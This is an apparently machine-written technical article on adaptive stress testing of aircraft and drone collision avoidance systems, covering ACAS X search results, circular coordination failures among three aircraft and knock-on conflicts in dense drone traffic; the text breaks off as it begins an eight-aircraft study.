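# Adaptive stress testing with many interacting agents

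## How adaptive stress testing searches a single encounter

Adaptive stress testing (AST) finds failures of a safety-critical system in simulation. A learning algorithm controls the events that would otherwise happen by chance, such as gusts of wind, a pilot's turns or a pedestrian's steps, and learns by trial which of them make the system fail. The search favors likely failures. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in September 2015, in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, to test a prototype collision avoidance system for airliners, starting with encounters between two aircraft. Engineers have since wanted the same kind of test for drones in dense traffic, cars among other cars and groups of software agents, where many agents act at once and react to one another, and such tests build on the search of a single encounter.

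### The problem

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) give the general form of the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. They divide a simulator into the *system under test*, which is the policy or software whose failures the engineers want to find, and the environment, which is everything else. At each time step, the system receives an observation and acts. The environment then changes in response to that action and to a *disturbance*, written $x$, which is anything random in the simulation that the search may set. One disturbance can include several numbers, such as a pilot's changes of speed, climb rate and heading in the same second.

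The *disturbance model* $p(x \mid s)$ gives the probability of each disturbance $x$ in each simulation state $s$, or its probability density if the disturbance is continuous. Engineers write the model from expert knowledge or fit it to recorded data. They also define a *failure event* $E$, the set of states that count as failures. For aircraft, this is usually a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

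The search then looks for the sequence of disturbances that solves

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E,$$

where $T$ is the step at which the run ends. The product is the *path likelihood*, the probability (or density) of the whole sequence of disturbances. It has this simple form because Lee and colleagues assume that, given the state, the disturbance at one step does not depend on the disturbances before it.

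Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure because a hostile enough environment can defeat almost any system. An oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment, and no driver, human or software, can avoid it. A search for any failure tends to return cases like that, which give an engineer little to fix. A failure that needs only ordinary behaviour from everyone else is far more informative.

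*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. AST searches for the most likely failure. It does not estimate the probability of failure, which is the sum of the probabilities of all paths that end in failure. A system with thousands of unlikely paths to a collision could be more dangerous than one with a single path that is somewhat more likely than any of them.

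### The reward

AST hands this problem to reinforcement learning, a family of algorithms that learn by trial to maximise a running total of rewards. Lee and colleagues define the reward as

$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step.} \end{cases}$$

The failure bonus $R_E$ is a non-negative constant, so a graze and a direct hit receive the same bonus. Once the search has found a failure, it can improve its score only by finding a more likely one.

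The *miss distance* $d$ measures how close a run without a failure came to having one. For aircraft, it is the distance between them at their closest point. The 2015 version of the method at first gave every run without a failure a reward of minus infinity. This matched the mathematical problem exactly but worked badly. A pass at 200 feet received the same reward as a pass at two miles, so the algorithm sampled more or less at random until it found a failure. Subtracting the miss distance from the reward instead makes closer passes score higher, which guides the search toward failures.

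The reward uses log-probabilities because reinforcement learning adds rewards, while a path's likelihood is a product of probabilities, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. Suppose one path to a collision needs three nudges of the controls, each with probability 0.1. Its likelihood is 0.001, and its log-probabilities sum to −6.9. Another path needs one violent swerve with probability 0.0001 and nothing else unusual, for a total of −9.2. The nudges therefore earn the higher reward. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) explain the log-probability as a penalty, because it is close to zero for a near-certain disturbance and falls towards minus infinity for a very unlikely one. They present this reward as background to their own tests of collision avoidance on ships.

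For a run that ends in a failure, the total reward is therefore

$$G = R_E + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log p(x_t \mid s_t) = R_E + \log \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t).$$

$R_E$ is the same for all failures and the logarithm is an increasing function, so the failure with the highest total reward is also the one with the highest path likelihood. (The published derivation credits the convexity of the logarithm, but monotonicity is the property that does the work.)

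A run without a failure scores $-d$, where $d$ is the miss distance, plus its log-likelihood. A failure outscores it only if $R_E + d$ is larger than the gap between the two log-likelihoods, so the units of $d$ matter. Two aircraft that avoid a near mid-air collision stay at least 100 feet apart, so with distances in feet, every miss loses at least 100 points. A failure can then be about $10^{43}$ times less likely than a miss and still outscore it. If an engineer measured the same distances in nautical miles and left the bonus $R_E$ at zero, the narrowest miss would lose less than 0.02 points, and the search could settle on an uneventful flight. A large enough $R_E$ prevents this.

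### Tree search, step by step

Several learning algorithms can maximise this reward. Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures by running the simulation many times. Each branch is a choice of disturbance, and each node is the resulting situation.

A small invented example shows the steps. Two airliners approach each other, one of them 600 feet above the other. Every second the search picks one of three moves for the pilot of the upper aircraft: hold altitude (probability 0.90), drift down (0.09) or dive (0.01). The failure bonus is zero, and distances are in feet. After ten runs, the tree holds these figures for the pilot's first move:

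| First move | Runs so far | Average total reward | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold altitude | 5 | −420 | 68 | −352 |
| Drift down | 3 | −250 | 88 | −162 |
| Dive | 2 | −260 | 107 | −153 |

*Selection.* The algorithm picks the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,x) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}}.$$

$Q(s,x)$ is the average total reward, from that point on, of the runs that made move $x$ in state $s$. $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state, and $N(s,x)$ is the number of times the algorithm chose $x$ there. The constant $c$ sets how much the search explores; the table uses 100, the value in the ACAS X experiments. Diving has a slightly worse average than drifting, but the algorithm has tried it only twice, so its exploration bonus is larger and the algorithm chooses it. A move's bonus shrinks as the algorithm tries it more often. The algorithm applies the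 same rule at each following second until it reaches a state that is not yet in the tree.

*Expansion.* It adds that situation to the tree as a new node.

During rollout, the search stops choosing moves and, from the new node on, samples them at random from the disturbance model until the encounter ends. In this example, the aircraft pass 180 feet apart.

In the update step, the algorithm scores the run −4.6 for the dive (the logarithm of 0.01), −6.4 for the moves after it and −180 for the miss, a total of −191. This raises the average for diving from −260 to −237. The algorithm also updates the averages of the later choices along the same path, then starts again from the beginning of the encounter.

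Early in the search, moves differ almost entirely in miss distance. Once both drifting and diving lead to collisions, only their log-probabilities distinguish them. The best run may well come from a random rollout, whose moves the tree does not store, so the algorithm separately records the best run so far and returns it at the end.

The real application needed two changes, because the collision avoidance software's internal state is hidden and a pilot's possible commands are continuous. The search chose *seeds*, numbers that fix the simulator's random draws for one step, and used progressive widening to limit how quickly it added new ones.

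### Two aircraft and ACAS X

The system under test was a prototype of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to succeed the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), in service since 1993. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe both as the last layer of protection, after flight planning and air traffic control. TCAS follows a long list of hand-written rules. ACAS X looks up the current situation in a table of penalties, which its designers computed by working backwards in time from possible collisions. A collision carries a large penalty and an alert a small one, so the action with the lowest penalty is often to wait a little longer before alerting.

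When not alerting the pilot becomes too risky, the system issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate. It typically does this 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. An advisory might tell the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, and the system can later strengthen it to 2,500 or reverse it. When both aircraft carry the equipment, they exchange messages so that the advisories do not send them in the same vertical direction.

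The simulation used a simple model of pilot reaction time. Every pilot obeyed perfectly, but five seconds after a first advisory and three seconds after any later one. During the first delay the pilot kept flying as intended, and during later delays the pilot kept following the previous advisory.

Lee and colleagues drew 100 starting situations from a statistical model of encounters that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had fitted to radar records of US airspace. The sampling procedure favours realistic geometries that are likely to lead to a near mid-air collision. Each starting situation stayed fixed during its search. Both aircraft carried the ACAS X prototype. The sensors had no noise and the equations of flight contained no randomness, so the only disturbances were the pilots' intentions. While a pilot was responding to an advisory, the search could control the aircraft's speed and turning but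 not its vertical motion. Each encounter lasted at most 50 one-second steps, and the search ran 2,000 iterations on each.

It found near mid-air collisions in 18 of the 100 encounters.

In one of them, ACAS X advised the first aircraft to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before its pilot reacted, so the first aircraft began its climb from below the second. The system detected this and reversed the advisory, but the reversal brought another delay, and the near mid-air collision came 36 seconds into the encounter. Other cases involved one aircraft turning at about one and a half times the standard rate, pilots who first manoeuvred hard against their advisory, and an aircraft that suddenly accelerated vertically towards another as they were about to pass. Most cases combined several causes.

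Lee and colleagues judged many of these to be operationally very rare. They also point out that sudden manoeuvres are even rarer than their model predicts, because real pilots receive an earlier traffic alert that makes them more careful, and the simulator leaves out its effect. This is a general weakness of the method, which looks for the most likely path according to the disturbance model, so errors in that model also affect the search's results. The path density of the altitude-crossing case was $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$, which is useful for a rough comparison with other paths but is not the probability of the event in real traffic.

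The 18 per cent is the share of starting situations, already chosen for being dangerous, in which an adversarial search found a failure, so it does not measure how often ACAS X fails. A different kind of study estimates the failure probability. In one set of nearly six million simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near mid-air collision probability of about 1.7 in 10,000, against 2.2 in 10,000 for TCAS.

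Lee and colleagues compared the tree search with direct Monte Carlo sampling, which draws runs from the disturbance model without steering them and keeps the best. Both methods got the same computing time on the same laptop, so the comparison accounted for the tree search's overhead. The tree search found more near mid-air collisions as the time grew, while direct sampling found none at any of the budgets compared. This gap is expected, since Katz and colleagues note that estimating an event with a probability of one in a billion takes billions of simulated encounters. However, direct sampling is the weakest reasonable baseline, and the comparison left out methods such as importance sampling, which also push simulations towards rare failures.

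### When the search finds nothing

In the other 82 encounters, the best run the search returned contained no near mid-air collision. For each, either no sequence of pilot behaviour leads from that starting point to a failure, or one does and 2,000 iterations were too few to reach it. The output doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The second can happen, because in the experiment with growing budgets some encounters that looked safe after a short search turned out not to be after a longer one.

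In theory, this form of tree search converges on the best solution as the number of iterations grows without limit, but that guarantees nothing at any particular budget. Corso and colleagues say that confidence in a system increases as further testing turns up no failures, which seems right, but AST does not quantify that confidence. Proving that no failure exists requires formal verification, which reasons about every possible behaviour of a mathematical model. Formal verification struggles with large systems, so engineers often apply it to simplified versions. AST lets them test the actual software, but it cannot prove that no failure exists.

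The same limit applies when the search finds a failure. The run it returns is the most likely failure it found, but a more likely one may exist.

Comparing two systems under the same conditions is one way to get more out of an imperfect search. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side from the same starting situations and seeds, and rewarded the search for making one fail while the other stayed safe. They searched 2,700 two-aircraft starting situations in each direction and kept the ten best runs from each situation. ACAS X failed where TCAS did not in 28 runs from 10 starting situations, and TCAS failed where ACAS X did not in 39 runs from 22. Runs that share a starting situation resemble one another, so the number of situations is probably a better guide than the number of runs. This result agrees with the large sampling studies that found ACAS X safer.

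### From aircraft to cars, ships and language models

The US standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018, and Lee and colleagues say their results contributed to the certification case. In the same year, Koren, Alsaif, Lee and Kochenderfer applied AST to autonomous cars, using deep reinforcement learning to look for failures. In this approach, a neural network learns to choose the disturbances and can replace the search tree.

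Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) applied adaptive stress testing to another aviation system in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*. They tested the part of a commercial flight management system, then in development, that predicts an aircraft's path from its waypoints and the conditions along the route. Their search scored each run only once it was complete, and it found more failures, and more likely ones, than the baseline methods.

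Adaptive stress testing was later used outside aviation. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) reviews earlier work on driving software in several simulators, autonomous electric ferries, and planners built on the language models DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2. For the planners, the disturbances are changes to the wording of the prompt.

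Earlier work on ships let the algorithm set another vessel's accelerations at short, fixed intervals, which could produce jerky, unrealistic tracks in which ships kept steering straight at their target. Sitorus and colleagues instead let it choose a new waypoint each time a vessel reaches its current one. They also gave the algorithm a memory of earlier observations, because their simulator exposes only part of its state. The trained adversary remained effective against a different version of the collision avoidance system.

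## Three aircraft and a failure that no pair can show

When two aircraft with ACAS X meet, they have to agree on which of them goes above the other. Three aircraft form three pairs, and each pair has to reach this agreement. After their two-aircraft tests, Lee and colleagues ran the same search on encounters between three aircraft and found a kind of failure that depends on all three agreements at once.

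### The experiment

The two-aircraft encounters started from a model fitted to radar records. For three aircraft, Lee and colleagues used the artificial Star model, which places the aircraft at equal angles on a circle, all heading for its centre. The model draws each aircraft's initial airspeed, altitude and vertical rate uniformly from a fixed range. It sets the distances so that, if nobody intervened, the aircraft would meet at the centre after about 40 seconds.

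All three aircraft carried the ACAS X prototype. The simulation worked as before, except that the search now controlled the intentions of three pilots at once. Lee and colleagues ran 1,000 iterations on each of 100 starting situations and found near mid-air collisions in 25 of those situations.

The two-aircraft search had found them in 18 of 100, but the two figures are not comparable. The Star model sends every aircraft to the same point at the same moment, which probably raises the count. Three aircraft also form three pairs that can collide, instead of one. But the three-aircraft search had half as many iterations and more disturbances to choose from, which probably lowers the count. The totals alone are not enough to separate these effects.

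A cleaner comparison runs the same encounters with and without the third aircraft. Billingsley, Espindle and Griffith did this for TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X, in *TCAS Multiple Threat Encounter Analysis* (2009). They generated a million encounters by drawing two aircraft from a radar-based model of US airspace and adding a third that would plausibly meet the first. They analysed the 253,720 in which the part of TCAS that handles several threats became active.

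| Near mid-air collisions | Two aircraft | Three aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Only without TCAS (TCAS prevented them) | 39,711 | 39,327 |
| Both with and without TCAS | 316 | 700 |
| Only with TCAS (TCAS caused them) | 203 | 1,055 |

The first two rows add up to 40,027 in both columns, so the number of near mid-air collisions that would have happened without TCAS did not change. The increase came from how the equipped aircraft responded to its advisories, partly because it could now collide with two aircraft. Adding the third aircraft increased the vertical separation between the first two in 42 per cent of the encounters, because TCAS gave a stricter instruction, and reduced it in 29 per cent.

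Only one aircraft in each of these encounters carried TCAS. It had no other TCAS aircraft to coordinate with, so the failure that Lee and colleagues found could not have occurred.

### How the coordination fails

TCAS and ACAS X use the same coordination scheme, which Katz and colleagues describe as leader and follower. In each pair, the aircraft with the lower transponder address leads. It chooses its direction first and sends the other a message, either "do not climb" or "do not descend". The other aircraft then chooses a manoeuvre consistent with that message.

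Suppose aircraft A has the lowest address, B the next and C the highest. In an ordinary encounter, A might choose to pass above both B and C, and B to pass above C. A climbs and C descends. B has to stay below A and above C. These demands conflict, so B holds its level while A passes above it and C passes below. This works because only one aircraft faces conflicting demands.

Now suppose A agrees to pass above B, B agrees to pass above C, and C agrees to pass above A. Each agreement makes sense for its own pair, but the three are impossible together, because C would have to fly below B and above A while A flies above B. Each aircraft has to climb for one neighbour and descend for the other. The addresses do not prevent this, because they determine who decides in each pair, not who flies higher.

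In the runs that Lee and colleagues found, all three aircraft received a "multi-threat" advisory with the same vertical rate. The pilots complied, and the aircraft closed on one another horizontally without gaining any vertical separation. In the plotted example, one aircraft first received an advisory to descend, another to climb, and the third to climb across another's altitude. The multi-threat advisories then replaced these instructions, and the near mid-air collision came 38 seconds into the encounter. Because the three aircraft ran identical software, they resolved the contradiction identically. Copies of a single learned policy share this hazard.

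The path density of this run was $5.8 \times 10^{-7}$. Another three-aircraft failure of almost the same length, in which one aircraft ran out of room, had a density of $1.0 \times 10^{-16}$. This suggests that the coordination failure depended far less on unusual flying by the pilots. However, the density covers only what happens after the run starts, so it leaves out how rarely three aircraft converge on one point.

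A search with two aircraft cannot find this failure, however long it runs, because the failure requires conflicting agreements and two aircraft make only one.

### Counting the arrangements

The following derivation, which is not part of the published experiment, shows how the problem grows with the number of aircraft. If each of the three pairs chooses freely which aircraft goes above, there are $2^3 = 8$ arrangements.

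| A and B | B and C | A and C | Order from the top | Contradictory demands on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A above | B above | A above | A, B, C | B |
| A above | C above | A above | A, C, B | C |
| A above | C above | C above | C, A, B | A |
| B above | B above | A above | B, A, C | A |
| B above | B above | C above | B, C, A | C |
| B above | C above | C above | C, B, A | B |
| A above | B above | C above | none | A, B and C |
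| B above | C above | A above | none | A, B and C |

Three aircraft can stack in $3! = 6$ orders, each with one aircraft in the middle. The other two arrangements are circular (A above B, B above C and C above A, or the reverse), and all three aircraft face contradictory demands.

With $n$ aircraft there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the share of arrangements that form a consistent order is

$$\frac{n!}{2^{\,n(n-1)/2}}.$$

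The chance of a consistent order is 75 per cent for three aircraft, 37.5 per cent for four and about 12 per cent for five. Four aircraft can run into trouble even in a consistent order, because two of them are in the middle. If both hold their level, only their existing difference in altitude separates them.

These shares are not probabilities of failure in real traffic, because they assume that every pair chooses between its two options at random with equal odds. Aircraft choose by altitude and vertical rate. TCAS, for example, projects a climb and a descent and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. An aircraft well above two others will normally pass above both, and choices that follow the existing order of altitudes can never form a circle. A circle therefore needs aircraft at similar altitudes, and probably also pairs that settle at different moments. A and B might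 settle while A is higher, then B and C while B is higher, and finally C and A after C has climbed past A.

All three pairs must also be in conflict at about the same time. The radar data that Billingsley and colleagues used contained 3,803 encounters with more than two aircraft and roughly 400,000 with two. The 3,803 include any case in which one aircraft met two others within ten seconds, even if those two were not in conflict with each other, so simultaneous conflicts between all three pairs are rarer than these figures suggest.

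### Too little room, and familiar failures made worse

Other runs failed because an aircraft had no room to maneuver. In one, an aircraft had a second below it and a third closing in from above, and the near mid-air collision came at 39 seconds. ACAS X advised the middle aircraft to cross another's altitude rather than stay between the two. Lee and colleagues doubt that any satisfactory way out existed by then. In their 2015 account, they add that the system would probably have had to act much earlier to prevent the third aircraft's descent, and they concede that the scenario is somewhat unfair as a test. Escaping one aircraft only to meet another is a much more common problem in dense drone traffic.

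Most of the two-aircraft failures also reappeared, and the third aircraft typically made them worse. Failures caused by fast turns did not reappear, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the Star model. So the choice of starting positions affects which kinds of failure the search can find, as well as how many. Lee and colleagues do not report how many of the 25 failures belong to each kind.

### What the developers knew, and what has changed

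When Lee and colleagues discussed the coordination failures with the ACAS X development team, they learned that the problem was already known and that both the TCAS and ACAS X teams were working on it. It can arise whenever aircraft that coordinate in pairs meet in larger numbers. The search had rediscovered, without access to the software's internal logic, a fault that the engineers considered real and important. This is good evidence that the method works with three aircraft, but weaker evidence that it finds faults experts would miss.

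It is harder to establish what the teams have done since. Version 7.1 of TCAS improved the rules for reversing an advisory and replaced some ambiguous instructions with "level off". But Billingsley and colleagues had already tested it in 2009, so it cannot be the fix that was still under way in 2015. In their three-aircraft encounters, with one equipped aircraft, it improved safety by only 0.45 per cent.

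Katz and colleagues (2025) still describe pairwise coordination in both TCAS and ACAS X. The systems share it so that they can work together, since TCAS will stay in service long after ACAS X arrives. They differ in how each aircraft handles several threats at once. TCAS works out a separate advisory for each threat. If the advisories all point the same way, it issues the strongest, and otherwise it applies a set of hand-written rules. ACAS X scores each possible action against each nearby aircraft and picks the action whose worst score is the least bad.

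This also suggests why an aircraft with contradictory messages stays level. ACAS X enforces a coordination message by heavily penalizing the actions it forbids. If one aircraft has sent "do not climb" and another "do not descend", both directions carry large penalties and the aircraft can do little else but level off. Each aircraft does this calculation alone, and Katz and colleagues describe no step in which three aircraft compare their agreements and break a circle.

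They do discuss an alternative in which all aircraft share their measurements and choose the best joint action. This approach could rule out circular agreements, but it needs more communication and computation and works poorly when uncertainty is high. Their article is a review, so the detailed standards may contain a specific remedy that it leaves out.

### A removal test

An engineer with 25 failing runs needs to know which failures depend on all three aircraft and which would happen with only two. Lee and colleagues sorted their runs by hand. A more systematic check, which they do not report using, is to delete one aircraft at a time and replay the run. The search already stores each failure as a sequence of seeds, so the check takes only one extra simulation per aircraft.

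Removing either of the two aircraft that collided always removes the collision, so the informative replay is usually the one without the third aircraft. Suppose A and B collide in the circular case. Without C, A and B have only one agreement to keep, in which one climbs and the other descends. The collision should then disappear, and if it does, the failure needed all three aircraft. If A and B instead crossed in altitude during a pilot's delay while C passed nearby, they would probably still collide without C, and the run would belong with the two-aircraft failures.

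In a larger group, the engineer can keep deleting agents as long as the failure persists, and stop when deleting any remaining agent would prevent it. The remaining agents still produce the failure, but they may not be the smallest group that does, because the result can depend on the order of deletion.

The main weakness is that the remaining aircraft do not fly the same encounter. Without C, the other two receive different advisories at different times, their pilots respond differently, and their positions drift from the original run. Lee and colleagues describe the same effect in their comparison of ACAS X with TCAS, in which the same seed can produce different disturbances once two simulations diverge. The mismatch may even begin at the first step if the simulator draws every pilot's moves from one random stream, because deleting C can shift C's draws to another pilot. The failure might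 then disappear only because the random draws changed.

Giving each aircraft its own seeds solves the problem of shifted draws. Replaying the recorded commands, such as each turn and change of speed, keeps the pilots' intentions the same after the runs diverge. But a command that was ordinary in the original state may be very unlikely in the new one, so the engineer has to recompute the path likelihood. Replaying commands suits the pilots in these experiments fairly well, because their intended commands are what they would have done with no conflict. It suits car drivers less well, because a driver who braked for the car in front would keep braking after that car had gone.

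If deleting an aircraft makes a failure disappear in replay, a new search with the remaining aircraft, from the same starting positions, tests whether the deleted aircraft was essential better than the replay alone does. If the search finds a collision about as likely as the original, counting only the remaining aircraft's disturbances, the deleted aircraft was not essential. If it finds none, the deleted aircraft may have been essential, or the search may have been too short.

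Deleting an aircraft also removes both its physical presence and its messages, so the engineer cannot tell which mattered. To find out, the engineer can leave the aircraft in place and change only the logic. Billingsley and colleagues did something similar when they kept both intruders but let TCAS respond to only one. The risk of a near mid-air collision was then about five times as high as with the full logic.

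## Knock-on conflicts in dense drone traffic

In the coordination failure, all three airliners were heading for the same point. In dense traffic, though, a third aircraft can start well clear of the other two and be endangered only because one of them takes evasive action. This is mainly a concern for small drones, which companies hope to fly in large numbers at low altitude, for example to deliver parcels.

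In *CAMDA*, Sunil, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2018) define a *conflict* as a prediction that two aircraft will come closer than the required separation within a set look-ahead time. An *induced conflict* arises when an aircraft manoeuvres to avoid one aircraft and so comes into conflict with another. A *knock-on chain* is a sequence of induced conflicts, each caused by the one before. Air traffic researchers call this the domino effect, the term used in *Stability of Spatially Distributed, Intersecting Aircraft Flows Under Sequential Conflict Resolution Schemes* (2010).

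Suppose drones must stay 50 metres apart, and drones A and B approach head-on. Each moves 25 metres to its right, and they pass safely. But C is flying alongside A, 60 metres to its right, and A's move cuts that gap to 35 metres. If C moves 15 metres further out to restore the 50 metres, it comes within 45 metres of D, the next drone in the row, and D has to move 5 metres. The chain stops there, because D's other neighbour is still 55 metres away.

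The length of the chain depends on the spare room between neighbouring drones. The table extends this invented example to a long row of equally spaced drones, each moving only as far as it must.

| Spacing in the row | Moves by A's neighbours, in order | Induced conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| 75 m | none | 0 |
| 60 m | 15 m, 5 m | 2 |
| 55 m | 20 m, 15 m, 10 m, 5 m | 4 |
| 52 m | 23 m, 21 m, 19 m and so on, down to 1 m | 12 |
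| 50 m | 25 m every time | one for every drone in the row |

Reducing the spacing from 55 to 52 metres triples the number of induced conflicts, and at 50 metres the chain never ends. Real drones can also climb, slow down or hover, so their chains are less regular. Two drones can also split an avoidance manoeuvre between them, but this does not always help. If A and C each cover half of the missing 15 metres, A moves 7.5 metres back towards B and reopens the first conflict.

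### How avoidance methods create new conflicts

*Review of Conflict Resolution Methods for Manned and Unmanned Aviation* (2020) compares several ways for software to choose an avoidance manoeuvre. In the *potential field* method, the predicted positions of two conflicting aircraft push each other apart, like charged particles. With two aircraft, the pushes are complementary, so neither aircraft needs to send a message. With more, the software adds up the pushes from all the conflicting pairs, and pushes from opposite sides can cancel out. An aircraft that is not yet in conflict adds no push, so the chosen manoeuvre can lead straight towards it.

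*Solution space* methods account for bystanders. They start from every speed and heading the aircraft can reach, remove those that would lead to a conflict with any nearby aircraft, and pick the smallest change that remains. But the calculation assumes that the other aircraft keep their current speed and heading. Two drones can pick the same gap at the same moment, so the review concludes that these methods need extra coordination rules when more than two aircraft are in conflict.

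Drones can also negotiate: each broadcasts its intended manoeuvre, checks it against the others and revises it until all the manoeuvres are compatible. In principle this handles chains of conflicts best, but every round takes time. The review's version allows at most five rounds, though according to the review a higher limit could give more robust manoeuvres.

A drone returning to its planned route can also cause a conflict. Katz and colleagues list how to return unmanned aircraft to their flight path automatically, without causing more conflicts, as an area of ongoing work.

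### The domino effect parameter

The usual measure of knock-on conflicts compares two simulations of the same traffic, one with avoidance switched off and one with it switched on. Some conflicts occur only with avoidance off ($R_1$), some occur in both simulations ($R_2$), and some occur only with avoidance on ($R_3$). The *domino effect parameter* (DEP) is

$$\text{DEP} = \frac{R_3 - R_1}{C_{\text{off}}} = \frac{C_{\text{on}}}{C_{\text{off}}} - 1,$$

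where $C_{\text{off}} = R_1 + R_2$ and $C_{\text{on}} = R_2 + R_3$ are the total numbers of conflicts. Suppose that 100 conflicts occur with avoidance off. With avoidance on, 40 of them disappear, 60 remain and 70 new ones appear, which makes 130. The DEP is 130/100 − 1 = 0.3. Sunil and colleagues interpret this as 0.3 secondary conflicts for every primary one.

The DEP is a net figure, so the value of 0.3 doesn't show the 70 new conflicts. Some of those 70 are coincidences, where a drone on a slightly different route happened to meet another drone later. The DEP also doesn't measure the length of the chains, so thirty separate pairs of conflicts and a single chain of thirty can produce the same value.

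A short derivation shows how the DEP grows with traffic. Suppose a flight of length $L$ meets $c$ conflicts per kilometre, and each conflict adds $d$ kilometres to the distance in which the drone can meet others. The number of conflicts on the flight, $n$, then satisfies

$$n = (L + d\,n)\,c, \quad\text{so}\quad n = \frac{L\,c}{1 - c\,d}.$$

Without avoidance, the flight would have met $Lc$ conflicts. If the number of flights stays the same, the DEP is therefore $cd/(1-cd)$, which is the sum of the series $cd + (cd)^2 + (cd)^3 + \dots$ Each conflict causes $cd$ further conflicts on average, each of those causes $cd$ more, and so on. Since $c$ is proportional to the traffic density $\rho$, the product $cd$ equals $\rho/\rho_{\max}$ for some critical density $\rho_{\max}$. This gives the approximation in Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2017), *Modeling Airspace Stability and Capacity for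 Decentralized Separation*:

$$\text{DEP} \approx \frac{\rho}{\rho_{\max} - \rho}.$$

At the critical density, each conflict causes one more on average, so the chains of conflicts never end. All aircraft would be manoeuvring continually, and none would reach its destination. The 2018 study takes this density as the theoretical capacity of the airspace. At a tenth of the critical density, there is about one extra conflict for every nine primary ones. There is one for every primary conflict at half the critical density, and there are nine at 90 per cent.

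For aircraft that fly direct routes at one altitude, the 2017 study gives the critical density as $\rho_{\max} = 1/(D \cdot k)$, where $D$ is the required separation and $k$ is the extra distance an aircraft searches for each conflict, mostly the airspace its detector scans ahead. With the study's airliner settings (a separation of 2.5 nautical miles, a speed of 500 knots and a look-ahead of five minutes), $k$ is about 42 nautical miles and the critical density is about 96 aircraft per 10,000 square nautical miles. To illustrate the formula for drones, suppose a separation of 50 metres, a speed of 15 metres per second and a look-ahead of one minute. Then $k$ is 900 metres and the critical density is about 22 drones per square kilometre. Both figures ignore the small extra distance an aircraft flies during the manoeuvre itself.

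The 2018 study tested the model in simulations of en-route airliner traffic, at ten densities from 8 to 80 aircraft per 10,000 square nautical miles. By comparison, the peak in the upper airspace over the Netherlands in 2017 was 32. One of the study's three experiments had 600 runs and more than 850,000 flights. Up to a density of about 40, aircraft met roughly as many conflicts per mile with avoidance on as with it off, as the model assumes. Above that, they met more with avoidance on. Sunil and colleagues suspect that chains of conflicts cluster in parts of the airspace, though they consider the deviation from the model too small to affect their capacity estimates much. Such clusters would matter most in a search for failures, but an average over the whole airspace smooths them out.

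### What encounter sets leave out

The standard evidence for a collision avoidance system comes from simulating very large numbers of encounters. According to Katz and colleagues, designers generate these encounters, each between two aircraft, from statistical models like the one used to test ACAS X. Stroeve reports in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* that developers of ACAS Xu, the version for larger unmanned aircraft, also used encounter models of manned aircraft because they had too few radar records of unmanned ones.

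An induced conflict needs a third aircraft, so a set of pairwise encounters, however large, cannot contain one. A run in which aircraft A turns sharply and misses B counts as a success, even if that turn would have taken A into the path of C. The run also ends soon after the pair has passed, so it omits most of the flight back to the planned route.

Stroeve found that two remotely piloted aircraft that strictly followed ACAS Xu's guidance for staying well clear could end up in a *livelock*, in which both keep manoeuvring without effectively getting past each other. Since no collision occurs, a search that looks only for near mid-air collisions would give such a run no failure bonus.

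Engineers have fewer tools for generating larger encounters. Pastor, Del Hierro and Barrado (2024), in *A Drone Encounter Model for Detect and Avoid Evaluation in U-space*, present a generator for conflicts between two or more drones. (U-space is the European framework of services for drone traffic.) They note that the literature had no well-defined way to generate encounters even between two drones.

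An earlier paper, *Testing Method for Multi-UAV Conflict Resolution Using Agent-Based Simulation and Multi-Objective Search* (Zou, Alexander and McDermid, 2016), built larger encounters out of pairs to test ORCA-3D, an open-source avoidance algorithm that several drones run at once. It fixed the starting position and velocity of one drone, the "own-ship", and placed every other drone on a path that conflicted with the own-ship's. A genetic algorithm then varied the encounters and kept the best ones, aiming to bring the own-ship within 20 metres of another drone, both horizontally and vertically, with as few drones as possible. It found such encounters more efficiently than random search did.

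The second aim plays the same role as path likelihood does in adaptive stress testing, since Zou and colleagues assume that encounters with fewer drones are more likely. The assumption is crude, but it gives the engineer the simplest failure to study. The more serious gap, which they acknowledge in a footnote, is that every intruder starts in conflict with the own-ship and the simulation ignores incidents between intruders. The method therefore misses bystanders that become involved only through an avoidance manoeuvre, and collisions that the own-ship causes between other drones. They advise anyone using the method in practice to explore both cases.

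### What happens when pairwise logic meets eight aircraft

In *Towards Scalable Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspaces with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Roux, Perotto and Picard measured how well a system designed for two aircraft works with more. They used a simplified version of ACAS Xu in which aircraft turn but do not climb or descend, and a table gives the cost of each turn against a single intruder. Two to eight aircraft started around a circle 45 kilometres across, with random shifts in their starting positions, and flew towards its centre at 800 kilometres per hour. They ran 50,000 simulations for each number of aircraft and each of six ways of combining the pairwise costs.

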